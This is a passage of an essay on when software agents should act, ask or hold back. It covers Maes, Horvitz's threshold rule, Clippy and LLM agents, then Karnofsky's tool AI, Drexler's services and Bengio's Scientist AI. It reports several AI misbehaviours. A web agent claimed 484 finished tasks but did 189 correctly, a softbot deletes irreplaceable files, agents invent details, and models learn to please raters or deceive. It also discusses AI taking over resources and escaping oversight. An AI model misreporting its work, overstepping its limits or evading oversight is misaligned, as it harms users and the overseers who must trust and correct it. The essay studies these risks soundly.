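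MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* describes HOMR, a music service from Maes's laboratory that used collaborative filtering, as Firefly did. A new user filled in a survey, and the program compared the answers with everyone else's to find the user's "nearest neighbors" and could then recommend their favourites. This resembles the mail agent's search for similar messages, but it looks for similar people. It is also a modest version of what Maes wanted after buying her car, a way for one person to benefit from another's experience.

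Kasbah went furthest, because its agents could make deals. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a trial on October 30, 1996, in which about 200 people traded for six hours during a symposium. Each person received three objects and 50 units of play money, called "bits", and could buy a bottle of wine for 70 bits at the end of the day. Sellers chose an opening price, a lowest acceptable price and one of three strategies. An "anxious" agent cut its price at a steady rate, a "greedy" one held out until near the deadline, and a "cool-headed" one fell between the two.

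An anxious agent with two months to sell the CD from Maes's example would have lowered its price from $12 to $10.50 after one month, halfway to its $9 limit, while a greedy one would still have been asking nearly $12. The selling agent looked for the buyer willing to pay the most and made an offer. If the buyer's agent accepted, the deal was binding, and both owners received a pager message to meet and exchange the goods for the money.

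The researchers had simplified these agents after early tests suggested that people were uncomfortable delegating a sale to an agent that behaved in complex, unpredictable ways. They came to think that users' acceptance might limit the intelligence of trading agents more than the technology did. This finding from Maes's own laboratory supports Shneiderman's point about predictability. The simpler agents changed their prices according to the time alone, and participants seemed to follow their behaviour with little trouble. Some people created three agents with different strategies to sell the same object, to check that each behaved as it should.

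*Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a later version of the marketplace, with agents that users could customise. Microsoft bought Firefly the same year, according to Elon University. Online shops and streaming services now routinely make recommendations based on the choices of similar people, leaving the decision to the user. Agents that haggle for consumers are much less common.

### Keeping mistakes cheap

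During the debate, an audience member asked how the two positions applied to cockpits and medical systems, where decisions are urgent. Maes answered that she had been working on a completely different kind of application. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, she said, "It is not a big deal." She had chosen such tasks because she believed agents that always did the right thing would be very hard to make. She also thought a great many tasks did not require such agents.

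Much of her case depends on this restriction. An agent that is right nine times out of ten is worth having if a mistake wastes a click, but perhaps not if the mistake is an unwanted payment. Her group's designs helped keep mistakes small. A Kasbah agent could never sell the CD for less than $9, however badly it bargained. Users could let the calendar agent act alone only on meetings that were some time away, which left them time to correct a mistake.

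The confidence figure measured only how clearly the user's past behaviour pointed to one action, so users had to allow for how harmful a mistake would be when they set the thresholds. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, later proposed calculating the threshold from the harms and benefits of acting.

### What LLM agents change

LLM agents strengthen some of Maes's premises. They can read the disorganised web that she thought nobody could visualise, so its lack of structure is now a better reason to delegate. They can also take on a task the user has never done before. Maes's mail agent became useful only after observing a repeated habit, and would have been no help with buying a car.

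Untrained users can now describe what they want in an ordinary sentence, as Maes hoped. This may spare them from learning the underlying software, but they have to learn about the agent instead. *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* (2025) identifies five barriers for novices. They have to work out what the agent can do, adapt to its rigid way of collaborating, and make sense of an overwhelming amount of communication. The agent also acts as if it has the user's complete trust, and it can't fully assess its own capabilities.

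Keeping mistakes minor is harder with LLM agents than it was with the agents of the 1990s. Maes's mail agent predicted only actions that its user had taken in similar situations, so it could put a message in the wrong folder but could not invent a new kind of action. An LLM agent with access to a mailbox, a browser and a payment card can combine them in ways that its user has never tried. Setting a separate threshold for each action is practical for a mail program with a handful of commands, but much less practical when nobody can list the possible actions in advance. Kasbah's price limit is better suited to LLM agents, because a spending limit works whatever the agent decides, provided that the payment software enforces it and the agent cannot change it.

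The plan for building trust is also harder to apply to LLM agents. The MIT agent's confidence came from a record of one person's choices, while most of an LLM agent's ability comes from text by other people. It may be able to predict how people usually answer an invitation but not how this user would. A language model's probabilities are about how a text will continue, so they can't simply replace the old confidence figure. The MIT agent could also show the stored cases that produced its prediction, whereas an LLM agent's explanations are more generated text. And because an LLM agent is capable on the first day, users may give it wide authority before they have seen how it behaves, which Maes and Kozierok advised against.

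Designers can restore part of the gradual approach. *DoubleAgents* (2025) presents an agent that organises seminars by email. The agent proposes a plan and an action, and the user can approve them or ask for new ones. If a reply raises something the agent's policies don't cover, it asks the user before continuing. Simulated speakers answer the messages, so a user can watch the agent handle several days of correspondence. The approval steps and written policies partly replace Maes's thresholds, although a user who has to approve every message saves less time.

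Maes still wants personal automation, but she has become critical of the industry's aims. In MIT Media Lab's *Mr. Maeda's Cozy AI Kitchen*, she says that AI research should create tools that help people make better decisions rather than try to surpass or replace them. In Masters of Scale's *What humans get and don't get from AI*, she objects to letting Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs and engineers choose what the future with AI will be.

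In a 2025 *WIRED* interview, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers found Maes as optimistic as ever about what agents could do for people. Three decades earlier, she had predicted that they would become indispensable and that people would dispute who was responsible for them. She now complained more specifically that "extremely naive" engineers were spending too little time on how people and computers interact. They had optimised their systems as engineering, she said, but "not at all" for "human-design issues". Agents were still easy to trick and still fell back on biased assumptions, even though the underlying models had improved, and users trusted their answers when they shouldn't. Maes warned that this recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period in which disappointment drives away funding and interest.

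## Rules for when an agent should act, ask or hold back

Shneiderman and Maes argued over which style of interface designers should generally prefer. Designers can also decide separately for each action, based on how likely the user is to want it and how much harm it would do if unwanted. Horvitz proposed a way to do this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He cited the 1997 debate and thought the two camps were growing further apart when they could have been borrowing from each other. He thought designers shouldn't use clever software to patch up a bad interface or give up useful automation for the sake of direct manipulation.

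In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program may take the next step, and the program chooses between acting, asking and waiting. Several of Horvitz's twelve principles for such interfaces are meant to limit the harm from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service, an offer should disappear if they ignore it, and a program that is uncertain should do less but do it correctly.

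### LookOut

Horvitz's test system, LookOut, added scheduling help to Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording, to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. The developers had trained the classifier on about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 that were not.

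LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, depending on the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. The user could correct the draft before saving it. If the message mentioned only "later in the week", LookOut displayed the whole week instead of guessing a time. It also waited before offering help, because timings from several users showed that people wanted more time to read longer messages. In one mode, an animated character asked the questions, and if nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz compared the intended manner to that of a courteous butler.

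Horvitz published no trial of whether LookOut saved anyone time. The lasting part of the work is the rule for choosing between the options.

### The threshold for acting

Let G be the goal that the program thinks the user may have, and *p* the probability that the user really has it. The program can act or not act, and the user may or may not have the goal, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, *u*, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility of each choice is the average over the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

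acting: p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

not acting: p × u(no act, G) + (1 − p) × u(no act, not G)

Horvitz drew these as two straight lines that cross at a threshold, p*. To find it, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms:

p* × [u(act, G) − u(no act, G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants the action. The bracket on the right is the harm of acting when the user does not. Solving for p* gives:

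p* = [u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G)] ÷ ([u(no act, not G) − u(act, not G)] + [u(act, G) − u(no act, G)])

The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. The program should act when *p* is above it.

Suppose a wanted action scores 1, and leaving the user to do the job by hand scores 0.4, so the benefit is 0.6. Leaving alone a user who wanted nothing scores 1. The threshold then depends on how bad an unwanted action would be:

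| Score for an unwanted action | Harm | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a draft appointment to close) | 1 | 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.625 |
| −9 (an invitation sent to a client) | 10 | 10 ÷ 10.6 ≈ 0.943 |
| −99 (a contract cancelled) | 100 | 100 ÷ 100.6 ≈ 0.994 |

Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling these scores to fit his range would not change the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

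The threshold also changes with circumstances. It rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted window is then more annoying, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the program fails to help. LookOut could calculate thresholds from utilities that the user supplied, or let the user set them directly, as Maes's mail agent did.

### When to ask instead

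Asking is usually a little worse than performing a wanted action, because the user has to answer, but much better than performing an unwanted one. If asking has a utility of 0.9 when the user has the goal and 0.8 when they don't, the same algebra gives two thresholds. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user has the goal is below about 0.29, act if it is above about 0.89, and ask if it is in between.

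If the unwanted action scores −9 instead of 0, the upper threshold rises to about 0.99 and the lower one doesn't change. When an unwanted action would do more harm, the program should therefore ask in some cases where it would otherwise have acted, but it should hold back in the same cases as before.

Questions disrupt a busy user more, so asking scores lower. If it scores only 0.6 and 0.5, asking is never the best choice for the draft appointment, and the program should go back to the single threshold of 0.625. For the client's invitation, asking is still worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.71 and 0.96. The program can therefore save its questions for actions that matter, which partly answers Shneiderman's complaint that questions break people's concentration. The calculation assumes that the user understands the question and answers it correctly.

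### Lumière, Clippy and Bob

Horvitz's group had already used a probability threshold in Lumière, a Microsoft research project that began in 1993 and tried to infer what help a software user needed. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues first checked whether human experts could infer this (*The Lumière Project*, 1998). The experts sat in another room, watched people work on spreadsheets and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure.

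Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously. They tried whatever feature the expert had mentioned, the expert took this as confirmation, and more advice led them further from their original task. Any program that estimates *p* from behaviour can make the same mistake, since its own suggestions change the behaviour.

The group's prototype for Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet, watched for signs such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause or a quick undo. A Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives, combined these signs to estimate the probability that the user wanted help, and covered about 40 kinds of problem. When that probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared. Horvitz's web page about the research, *Lumiere Project*, describes a slider on this window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If the user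 ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

Office 97 included a descendant of this system, the Office Assistant, whose default character was the paperclip people came to call Clippy. It could reason about thousands of goals in each program but left out much of the research. It kept no lasting profile of users, ignored their skill and considered only a few recent actions. Most importantly, the Bayesian part offered help only when the user asked for it. A separate and simpler set of rules decided when the character should offer a tip unprompted. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard of this plan, they were concerned that it would distract people.

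Under one notorious rule, Clippy offered to help with a letter whenever someone typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "really *the* mistake" in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. Accepting the offer opened a complicated series of dialog boxes, and most of the options went unused. In Horvitz's terms, *p* should be only the probability that the person wants help, and typing "Dear" is weak evidence of that, even though it is strong evidence that the person is writing a letter. The clumsy dialog boxes also made the benefit of acting small, so the threshold should have been high.

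One of the researchers told *The Economist* that Microsoft had used too little of the technology. Sinofsky does not think using more of the research would have saved Clippy. He says the Bayesian approach was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Office 97 shipped without the user-set threshold and the slider, so Clippy's failure can't show whether they would have worked.

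Microsoft Bob, launched in January 1995, failed for somewhat different reasons. It covered Windows with a cartoon home where a puppy guided people as they clicked on a pad of paper to write a letter or a chequebook to manage their money. In Sinofsky's account, technically minded reviewers wouldn't accept this layer over Windows. The Office team concluded that a complete cartoon world would not work and placed a character beside the ordinary menus instead. Bob's failure is poor evidence against delegating tasks to software, because Bob had little authority to act despite its strong persona.

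Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would come with Clippy switched off, and a product manager said the software was now so easy to use that the character was no longer needed. *Intelligent Failures*, a study of 1,148 Clippy memes, found that the jokes rely on a contrast between kinds of intelligence, in which Clippy is especially poor at dealing with people.

### Forbidding side effects

Horvitz's rule weighs the harm an action would do if unwanted against the probability that the user wants it, so a high enough probability can always justify the risk. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had earlier proposed forbidding some effects outright. They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and applied the idea to "softbots", programs that operate other software.

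In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. The softbot pursues the right goal, since the user does want the space, but the way it reaches that goal causes harm.

Weld and Etzioni introduced a constraint called "dont-disturb" to prevent this. If a condition holds when the agent starts, it must still hold after every step of the plan. To protect the documents, the user could specify that every file must be either on a backup tape or still on the disk:

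dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

Here *f* stands for any file, and ∨ means "or". Before the planner adds a command to delete paper.tex, it checks the command's effects against the constraint. Deletion makes the second part false, so the plan is safe only if the first part is true. The planner can add a step that copies paper.tex to tape, or look for another way to free up space. If it can do neither, the agent must refuse the request.

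A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to clean up after itself by the time it finishes. For example, an agent searching old mail may decompress files but should compress them again afterwards. Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's request, which takes priority over restore. Neither constraint requires the agent to fix things that were already wrong when it started.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function but chose constraints, because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while one that only has to stay within limits can stop at the first plan that does. Their guarantee holds only if the agent has complete and correct information, nothing else changes the world while it works, and every action has predictable effects. A softbot that wrongly believed paper.tex was on tape would delete it. They also left open how to limit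 the use of resources that a task has to consume, since banning their use would stop the task.

An LLM agent working on the web meets none of those conditions. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of protected conditions but checks them by inspection. In its system, TaskVM, a user who postpones a briefing by a day can mark a paid flight booking as something to preserve. After the agent changes the calendar and the team announcement, a separate verifier, which does not see the agent's reasoning, checks fresh screens to confirm that the date has changed and the booking has not. TaskVM also labels each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for it.

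On 36 test tasks, TaskVM kept to these conditions better than agents that followed a procedure, but it used more computing. In a study with 37 people, it also increased participants' trust and their sense that they could recover from errors. Yang and colleagues replayed the same outcomes in both interfaces, so the extra trust came from the display alone, not from fewer mistakes by the agent. Inspection can also come too late to prevent an irreversible change, and it misses anything the user did not list or the screen does not show.

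### Planning with the user

Designers of LLM agents have returned to the choice between acting and asking, usually without explicit utilities. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The prototype asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows its plan as a list of steps. The user can edit the plan and must accept it before the prototype carries it out. For example, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells a particular laptop charger can correct a plan to look for it on Amazon before the agent wastes time there.

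Another part of Magentic-UI, the action guard, decides whether a step needs approval. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may do anything from opening a menu to placing an order, so a language model judges each case. The guard resembles a version of Horvitz's rule based on harm, with little weight given to *p*.

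For other interruptions, Mozannar and colleagues told the model to ask for help only after it had done its best without the user. They arrived at this instruction through informal testing, and they say the main obstacle to improving it is the lack of any reliable signal for when an interruption is right.

### Pausing at a choice

*Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) built such a signal by hand for one group of users. Four blind or partly sighted people used a web agent for a week and made 638 requests, of which 576 were feasible tasks. The agent reported finishing 484 but had done only 189 correctly. It had plainly failed at 113. In the other 182, the user had left something out or several options fitted the request, and the agent had chosen without asking. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price and never mentioned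 the other flavours. Follow-up interviews found that in 95% of such cases the participants had not known there was a choice.

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, which pauses at these points. At each step, the model generates questions about whether the request is ambiguous and answers them itself. If it finds an ambiguity, it first gathers enough detail for the user to make an informed decision, then stops and presents the options.

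The researchers tested Morae on 256 of the recorded tasks, half of which required a pause. It paused at the right step in 69.8% of the tasks that required one, and 59.7% of its pauses were correct. The same underlying model, simply instructed to pause when preferences were unclear, did so at the right step in only 18.6% of the tasks that required it. Compared with Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time, Morae did better on tasks that required a pause (65.6% success against 50.8%) but worse on those that didn't (44.8% against 55.5%). Newer models should do better on both, but an agent that looks harder for reasons to pause will still tend to pause needlessly at times. Only about a third of the feasible requests in the field study were ambiguous, so a larger share of pauses would probably be needless in everyday use than in the test.

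Ten other blind or partly sighted people then tried nine tasks with Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the agent that Morae extends:

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time taken | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

All ten participants preferred Morae despite the extra time. Its pauses may not fully explain this preference, because Morae also gave spoken and other audible feedback, while Operator sent pictures of a remote screen that screen readers could not use. One participant was happy to let the agent carry on alone but thought others would want more pauses. Peng and colleagues now propose a score for each step and an adjustable threshold, with payments triggering a pause more readily than scrolling. LookOut had a similar mechanism in 1999.

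### Working out whether a question is worth asking

Other researchers have gone back to explicit calculation. *Value of Information* (2026) has a language model estimate how much the answer to a possible question would improve its decision, and ask only if the improvement outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how much closer the answer should bring the model's estimate of the user's goal to the real one.

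*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds the possibility that a user will correct the agent after it acts. If a correction is easy, the agent may do better to act without asking first. On a test of how well agents satisfy users' preferences, this method scored 56–59%, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked, by around 6%. Asking more often therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, even before counting the user's time.

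The gain from asking also depends on timing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing a decision to someone else is most valuable before the agent commits to an action, and may become less valuable as side effects build up. For example, a question about the dentist's late fee is of little use once the agent has confirmed the booking.

Sometimes the agent can find the answer without the user. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents must choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that can deliver by a deadline they haven't been told. An agent may search for the deadline in a packet of documents, some of which are decoys, or calculate costs, or ask. The person has limited attention and several agents may need it, so a question from one agent can delay an answer to another. Horvitz's rule covers a single program and a single user, and leaves out this delay.

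Without such methods, language models tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier tests in which ten models asked for clarification too rarely, especially in longer conversations, and agents invented missing details instead of asking for them. Its own test pairs situations where an agent should hold back with matching ones where it should act, so an agent can't do well on both by always asking or never asking.

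### Where the rules break

The threshold rule depends on the agent's probabilities being well calibrated, which means that among all the cases to which the agent assigns 0.95, it is right about 95% of the time. Suppose an agent is considering the client's invitation, where the threshold is 0.943. It reports 0.95, but in such cases it is right only 80% of the time. The agent follows the rule and acts, which scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9), or −1 on average. This is worse for the user than doing nothing, which scores 0.52.

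An agent's calibration is hardest to check on risky tasks, where it matters most. Distinguishing an agent that is right 99.4% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time takes several thousand comparable decisions, and few people delegate the same risky task that often. LookOut, by contrast, made one kind of decision repeatedly, so it could learn from what its user did next. In Morae, the same model that might miss an ambiguity also checks for it.

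As the worst outcome gets worse, p* approaches 1, so an agent that could do unlimited harm ends up asking about everything or doing nothing. Designers can avoid this by capping the damage, as Kasbah's price limits did, or by forbidding certain effects, as Weld and Etzioni proposed. But these measures only cover effects the designers have thought of. The formula doesn't account for side effects, because it gives a wanted action the same score however the agent carries it out. In the disk example *p* is 1, so under the formula the softbot should go ahead, even though its plan destroys the documents. To prevent this, the agent would have to score each plan by all its likely consequences, including those for people other than the user.

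Someone also has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default values that users could change, but few people could say whether an unwanted invitation is nine times or ninety times as bad as an unwanted draft. That difference can decide whether the agent acts or asks. In *Value of Information*, the experimenters set and varied the penalty for asking a question themselves. Their results show that the calculation works once someone has put a value on the user's attention. In Magentic-UI, the developers' labels and their instruction to interrupt as little as possible take the place of numerical utilities. These choices determine how much risk a user bears, and the user may never learn that anyone made them.

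## The case for keeping powerful AI as a tool

Under Horvitz's rule, a program that could do unlimited harm should almost never act without asking. In a May 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI, which would never act at all. The institute was a research group that wanted to build "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that people could safely leave to pursue its goals. Both sides had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle any intellectual task at least as well as people can. Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed an AGI would be an agent.

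### A planner that stops at the plan

A reader reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Its main example is Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky thought the software planned routes far better than he did, but it had nothing to gain from his taking a particular route, so it had no reason to trick him.

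He described a tool and an agent as programs with two steps each:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Calculate which action would maximise a quantity P, given the existing data D | Calculate which action would maximise a quantity P, given the existing data D |
| **Step 2** | Summarise the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well | Carry out the action |

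Because step 1 is the same for both, a tool can plan as well as an agent. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose either version of step 2 whenever step 1 is a distinct part of the program, as he believed it was in nearly all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

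Karnofsky's claim about honesty rests on the same description. Step 1 finds the action that would maximise P if someone took it, but nothing instructs the tool to make P high, so a misleading report would serve no purpose. He called it a "category error" to say that such a program wants something. He accepted that the tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first.

For the same reason, Karnofsky did not want people to confuse tools with "oracles", the question-answering systems that safety researchers had already discussed. Those researchers usually pictured an oracle as a confined agent whose goals might conflict with its owners'. He thought a tool would have no goals, so it would not need to be confined. A tool might even help people work out how to build a safe agent, since they could give it a proposed goal and see which actions it recommended before giving that goal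 to a system that could act.

Karnofsky was "not highly confident" that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before acting. His evidence came from software whose steps programmers had written. In a large language model, any planning ability comes from training, and no programmer writes a separate planning step.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky had tried out the argument a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work was important. They discussed it by phone and email that May and June, and agreed to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

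In one email, Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. It then uses a fixed set of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action whose outcome scores highest. Only the prediction function would have to do something that existing people and computers can't, so Karnofsky asked Tallinn which part worried him.

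Tallinn objected to the prediction function, where he thought Karnofsky had hidden every difficulty. He asked what the system would do with an extremely hard question, such as a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and what would stop it from taking over more resources to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that prediction is just a calculation, and that people can consider an action without performing it. His reply works for a calculation with fixed inputs and a fixed method. It is less convincing for a system that chooses how to investigate a question, because running a search or an experiment is already an action.

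Tallinn also pointed out that someone could attach a "master" program to the tool, a simple loop that asks it for the best action, carries that action out and asks again. His example kept asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. He was more worried about a person asking the tool how to take over the world, and thought the first reckless owner would probably succeed. He considered the tool safe if its user had good intentions and accepted checks by other people.

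Karnofsky therefore claimed only that a tool would not work against its own user. Tallinn thought even this required too many things to go right. He saw a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never help anyone build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky expected an AGI to be a tool if one appeared suddenly, but he thought it more likely that people using specialised AI would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

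### Self-improvement, data collection and races

One of the three objections Karnofsky answered in the 2012 critique was that an AGI would emerge from a program that rewrote its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that self-improving algorithms had so far caused few "explosions" in software, and that a tool could also go through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and come out as a better tool. He added that a program capable of improving itself so dramatically would probably already be powerful enough to be very useful as a tool.

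He had given Tallinn another reason. A machine could learn chess by trial and error because programmers can simulate a chessboard perfectly, but learning general intelligence that way seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. He therefore expected people to understand intelligence before programming it. Instead, developers made language models broadly capable by training them on text, without first understanding how intelligence works.

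Another objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its existing data as fixed and can report what further data would help. People might let it take a few safe actions, such as web searches, and drop particular review steps once experience showed they weren't needed. Maes had similarly planned for her mail agent to gain authority as its user came to trust it. But each review step removed makes the tool a little more like an agent.

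The last objection was that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the institute's research on Friendliness, because using it would slow the project down. He recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was a fair reply to the institute, but it means that tool AI depends on someone else to enforce those measures.

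### Four premises

Karnofsky's safety case depends on four premises:

1. Developers can separate planning from execution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, soon disputed that this would make planning safe.
2. The tool's report is honest, and the person reading it can understand it.
3. A person really reviews the report before acting on it, and can reject it.
4. Tools are useful enough that people will settle for them, which the essayist Gwern Branwen later denied.

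Karnofsky said least about the third premise. A driver can review a route from Google Maps at a glance, and loses only a few minutes if it is slow. Experts might need months to check a plan for reorganising a power grid, and they might discover a mistake only when the power fails. Each later version of the argument is an attempt to strengthen one or more of the premises.

### Drexler's bounded services

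In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, dropped the assumption that general intelligence has to be in one system and treated AI as the product of research and development. His slides from January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give his reasoning. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can automate tasks. Automating the tasks of AI development makes AI improve faster, which allows further automation. The eventual result is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can together do whatever people want done, including developing new services.

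*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) explains that each service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might design a bridge, another might check the design against safety standards, and a third might estimate the cost. Each could do its job better than any human engineer without needing a goal that outlasted the job. Drexler did not rule out agents, but he called them "a class of service-providing products" rather than a necessary engine of progress, in a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*.

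This answers the objection about self-improvement better than Karnofsky does. AI can speed up its own development without any system rewriting itself, so developers have less reason to build one that does. Dividing work among services also makes review easier, since people can check a bridge design and a cost estimate separately. But someone could link a service that plans to others that spend money and send messages, and the combination would be an agent even if every part were bounded. Tallinn's master program would then have more parts to call on.

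### Scientist AI

Karnofsky considered the instructions programmers would write for a tool and inferred that it would have no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks current training methods can instil goals that nobody wrote down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. First, a language model learns to imitate human writing, and people write in pursuit of goals, sometimes deceptively. Second, developers often go on to use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results, such as the approval of human raters. So even a chatbot that can only answer questions may learn to say what pleases people.

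Their alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to explain the world without trying to change it. In the 2025 plan, a world model generates causal theories that fit the data. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. The machine keeps no memory of earlier questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one question to the next.

The inference machine averages over theories instead of choosing one, giving more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight, so ten bits of hidden instructions would divide it by 1,024. Suppose two equally short theories explain the data on a new solvent equally well. One implies that the solvent is harmless, and the other that it has a 20% chance of injuring a worker. A system that picked the first theory would report no risk, but Scientist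 AI should report 10%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals to be a dangerous agent. They keep the intelligence, restrict the system's actions to estimating probabilities, and design the training to prevent goals from forming. In principle, removing either the ability to act or the goals would be enough, but they limit both in case one safeguard fails.

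They want scientists to use Scientist AI for research, and developers to use it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm under every plausible reading of the safety rules, and software would block the action if the risk was too high. This would spare people much of the reviewing described in the third premise, although they would still have to define harm and set the acceptable level of risk. But the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so its developers would have to keep up with the companies building agents.

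### Contextualisation, consequence invariance and the generator

Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea (Nolan, 2025, *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's account of the design, describes how the system would learn from human writing without adopting the writers' beliefs or aims.

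Their method, contextualisation, rewrites the training data to record who said what. The false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them. A system trained on contextualised data would learn more about the people making the claims, and would have to work out separately whether the claims were true. Users could then ask about the fact itself instead of what people say about it. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system would not lie, though it might withhold knowledge.

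Consequence invariance is the rule that developers must never train a predictor by rewarding or selecting it for what its predictions bring about. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, the system could learn to publish alarming ones, which would make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. Under consequence invariance, training compares the system's answers only with a fixed set of data. The system can still predict that a forecast would cause a panic, but training never rewards it for causing one.

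The current design also has a generator, which proposes hypotheses, arguments and questions, and an estimator, which judges them and gives probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues think the generator can safely be biased or even self-serving, because the estimator checks its output. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. The comparison is weaker outside mathematics, where a competent judge may accept a clever argument that is wrong.

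### The 2026 safety argument

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals. They compare every predictor with an ideal one that would reason perfectly from the same data and initial assumptions. The training loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones.

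The designers choose a harm to prevent, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the chance of this harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set factor, compared with a system that never answered. The odds in this comparison come from the ideal predictor.

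The result involves two quantities. To define the first, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the predictors are set up at random, before training. *C* is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

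Within each band, the dangerous share is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

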